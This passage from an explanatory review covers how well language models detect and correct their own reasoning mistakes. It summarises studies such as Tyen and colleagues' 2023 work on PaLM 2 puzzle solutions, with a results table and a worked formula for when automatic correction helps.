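In several of the results above, models seem to have had information about their mistakes that their outputs didn't report. LLaMA-2-7b did little better than chance at judging its own TruthfulQA answers, but HaloScope detected errors in the same answers from the model's activations with an AUROC of 78.6%. On HotpotQA, the stated confidences of the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.50, while its token probabilities reached 0.72. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) goes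 further and argues that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem can be solved, but their outputs don't report it.

This evidence is suggestive, but a detector can succeed even if the model has not recognised a mistake. HaloScope, for instance, might partly detect difficult questions rather than false answers. Doubts in a model's written reasoning are also ambiguous evidence. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted these doubts as declining to answer, precision fell, so the models also voiced doubts about questions they could have answered. One of the models had learned to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length, so its doubts may often be a habit.

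A model can also fail to recognise a mistake only because it has reasoned too little. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counted them by spelling out the word letter by letter.

### Finding a mistake and correcting it

When a model writes out its reasoning, a reader can check where an answer went wrong as well as whether it did. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google language model, to five kinds of simple puzzle, and marked the first mistake in each. For four of the five kinds, at least three people checked each solution and almost always agreed.

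The researchers then asked five language models to find the first mistake, or to say that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right on only 52.9% of the solutions overall. Asking about each step separately, and asking for reasoning about each step, made the models more likely to report mistakes in flawless solutions, probably because each extra question is another chance for a false alarm.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct mistakes, the researchers told it where the first one was. The model kept the earlier steps, generated replacements for the wrong step until one differed from the original, up to a limit of eight, and continued from there. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The first column of figures gives the best accuracy at finding mistakes achieved by any combination of model and prompting method.

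| Task | Mistakes found | Wrong answers corrected, true place given | Wrong answers corrected, random place | Right answers spoiled, true place given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.7% | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 75.0% | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 44.3% | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

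Given the location of a mistake, the model corrected between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many answers as it did from a random step. But the paper's title overstates how well the model can correct mistakes, because more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, even with the exact location. Some right answers also became wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.

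In practice, mistakes have to be found before they can be corrected. Tyen and colleagues simulated mistake finders of varying accuracy and concluded that, on most tasks, correction does more good than harm once the finder is right about 60% to 70% of the time. They then trained a small model to find mistakes on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, holding out each task in turn. It beat a larger model without this training on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well below what correction required.

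Newer language models are much better at reasoning than these older ones, but locating mistakes was still difficult in 2025. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave language models a student's wrong solution to a maths problem together with a correct reference solution, and reported that they still could not spot the errors. A model can therefore have the right answer and still fail to find where another solution went wrong.

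Whether automatic correction is worthwhile also depends on how accurate the model already is. If the procedure corrects a share *g* of wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of right ones, a model with accuracy *a* gains

(1 − *a*)*g* − *ah*.

For tracking shuffled objects, *g* is 43.9% and *h* is 6.7%. A model that is right half the time would improve to 68.6%, but one that is right 99% of the time would fall to 92.8%. The break-even accuracy is about 87%. Tyen and colleagues estimated *h* from only 45 right answers per task, three of which changed here, so the exact figure is uncertain. Above the break-even accuracy, a team would do better to send the marked step to a person than to let the model rewrite it.
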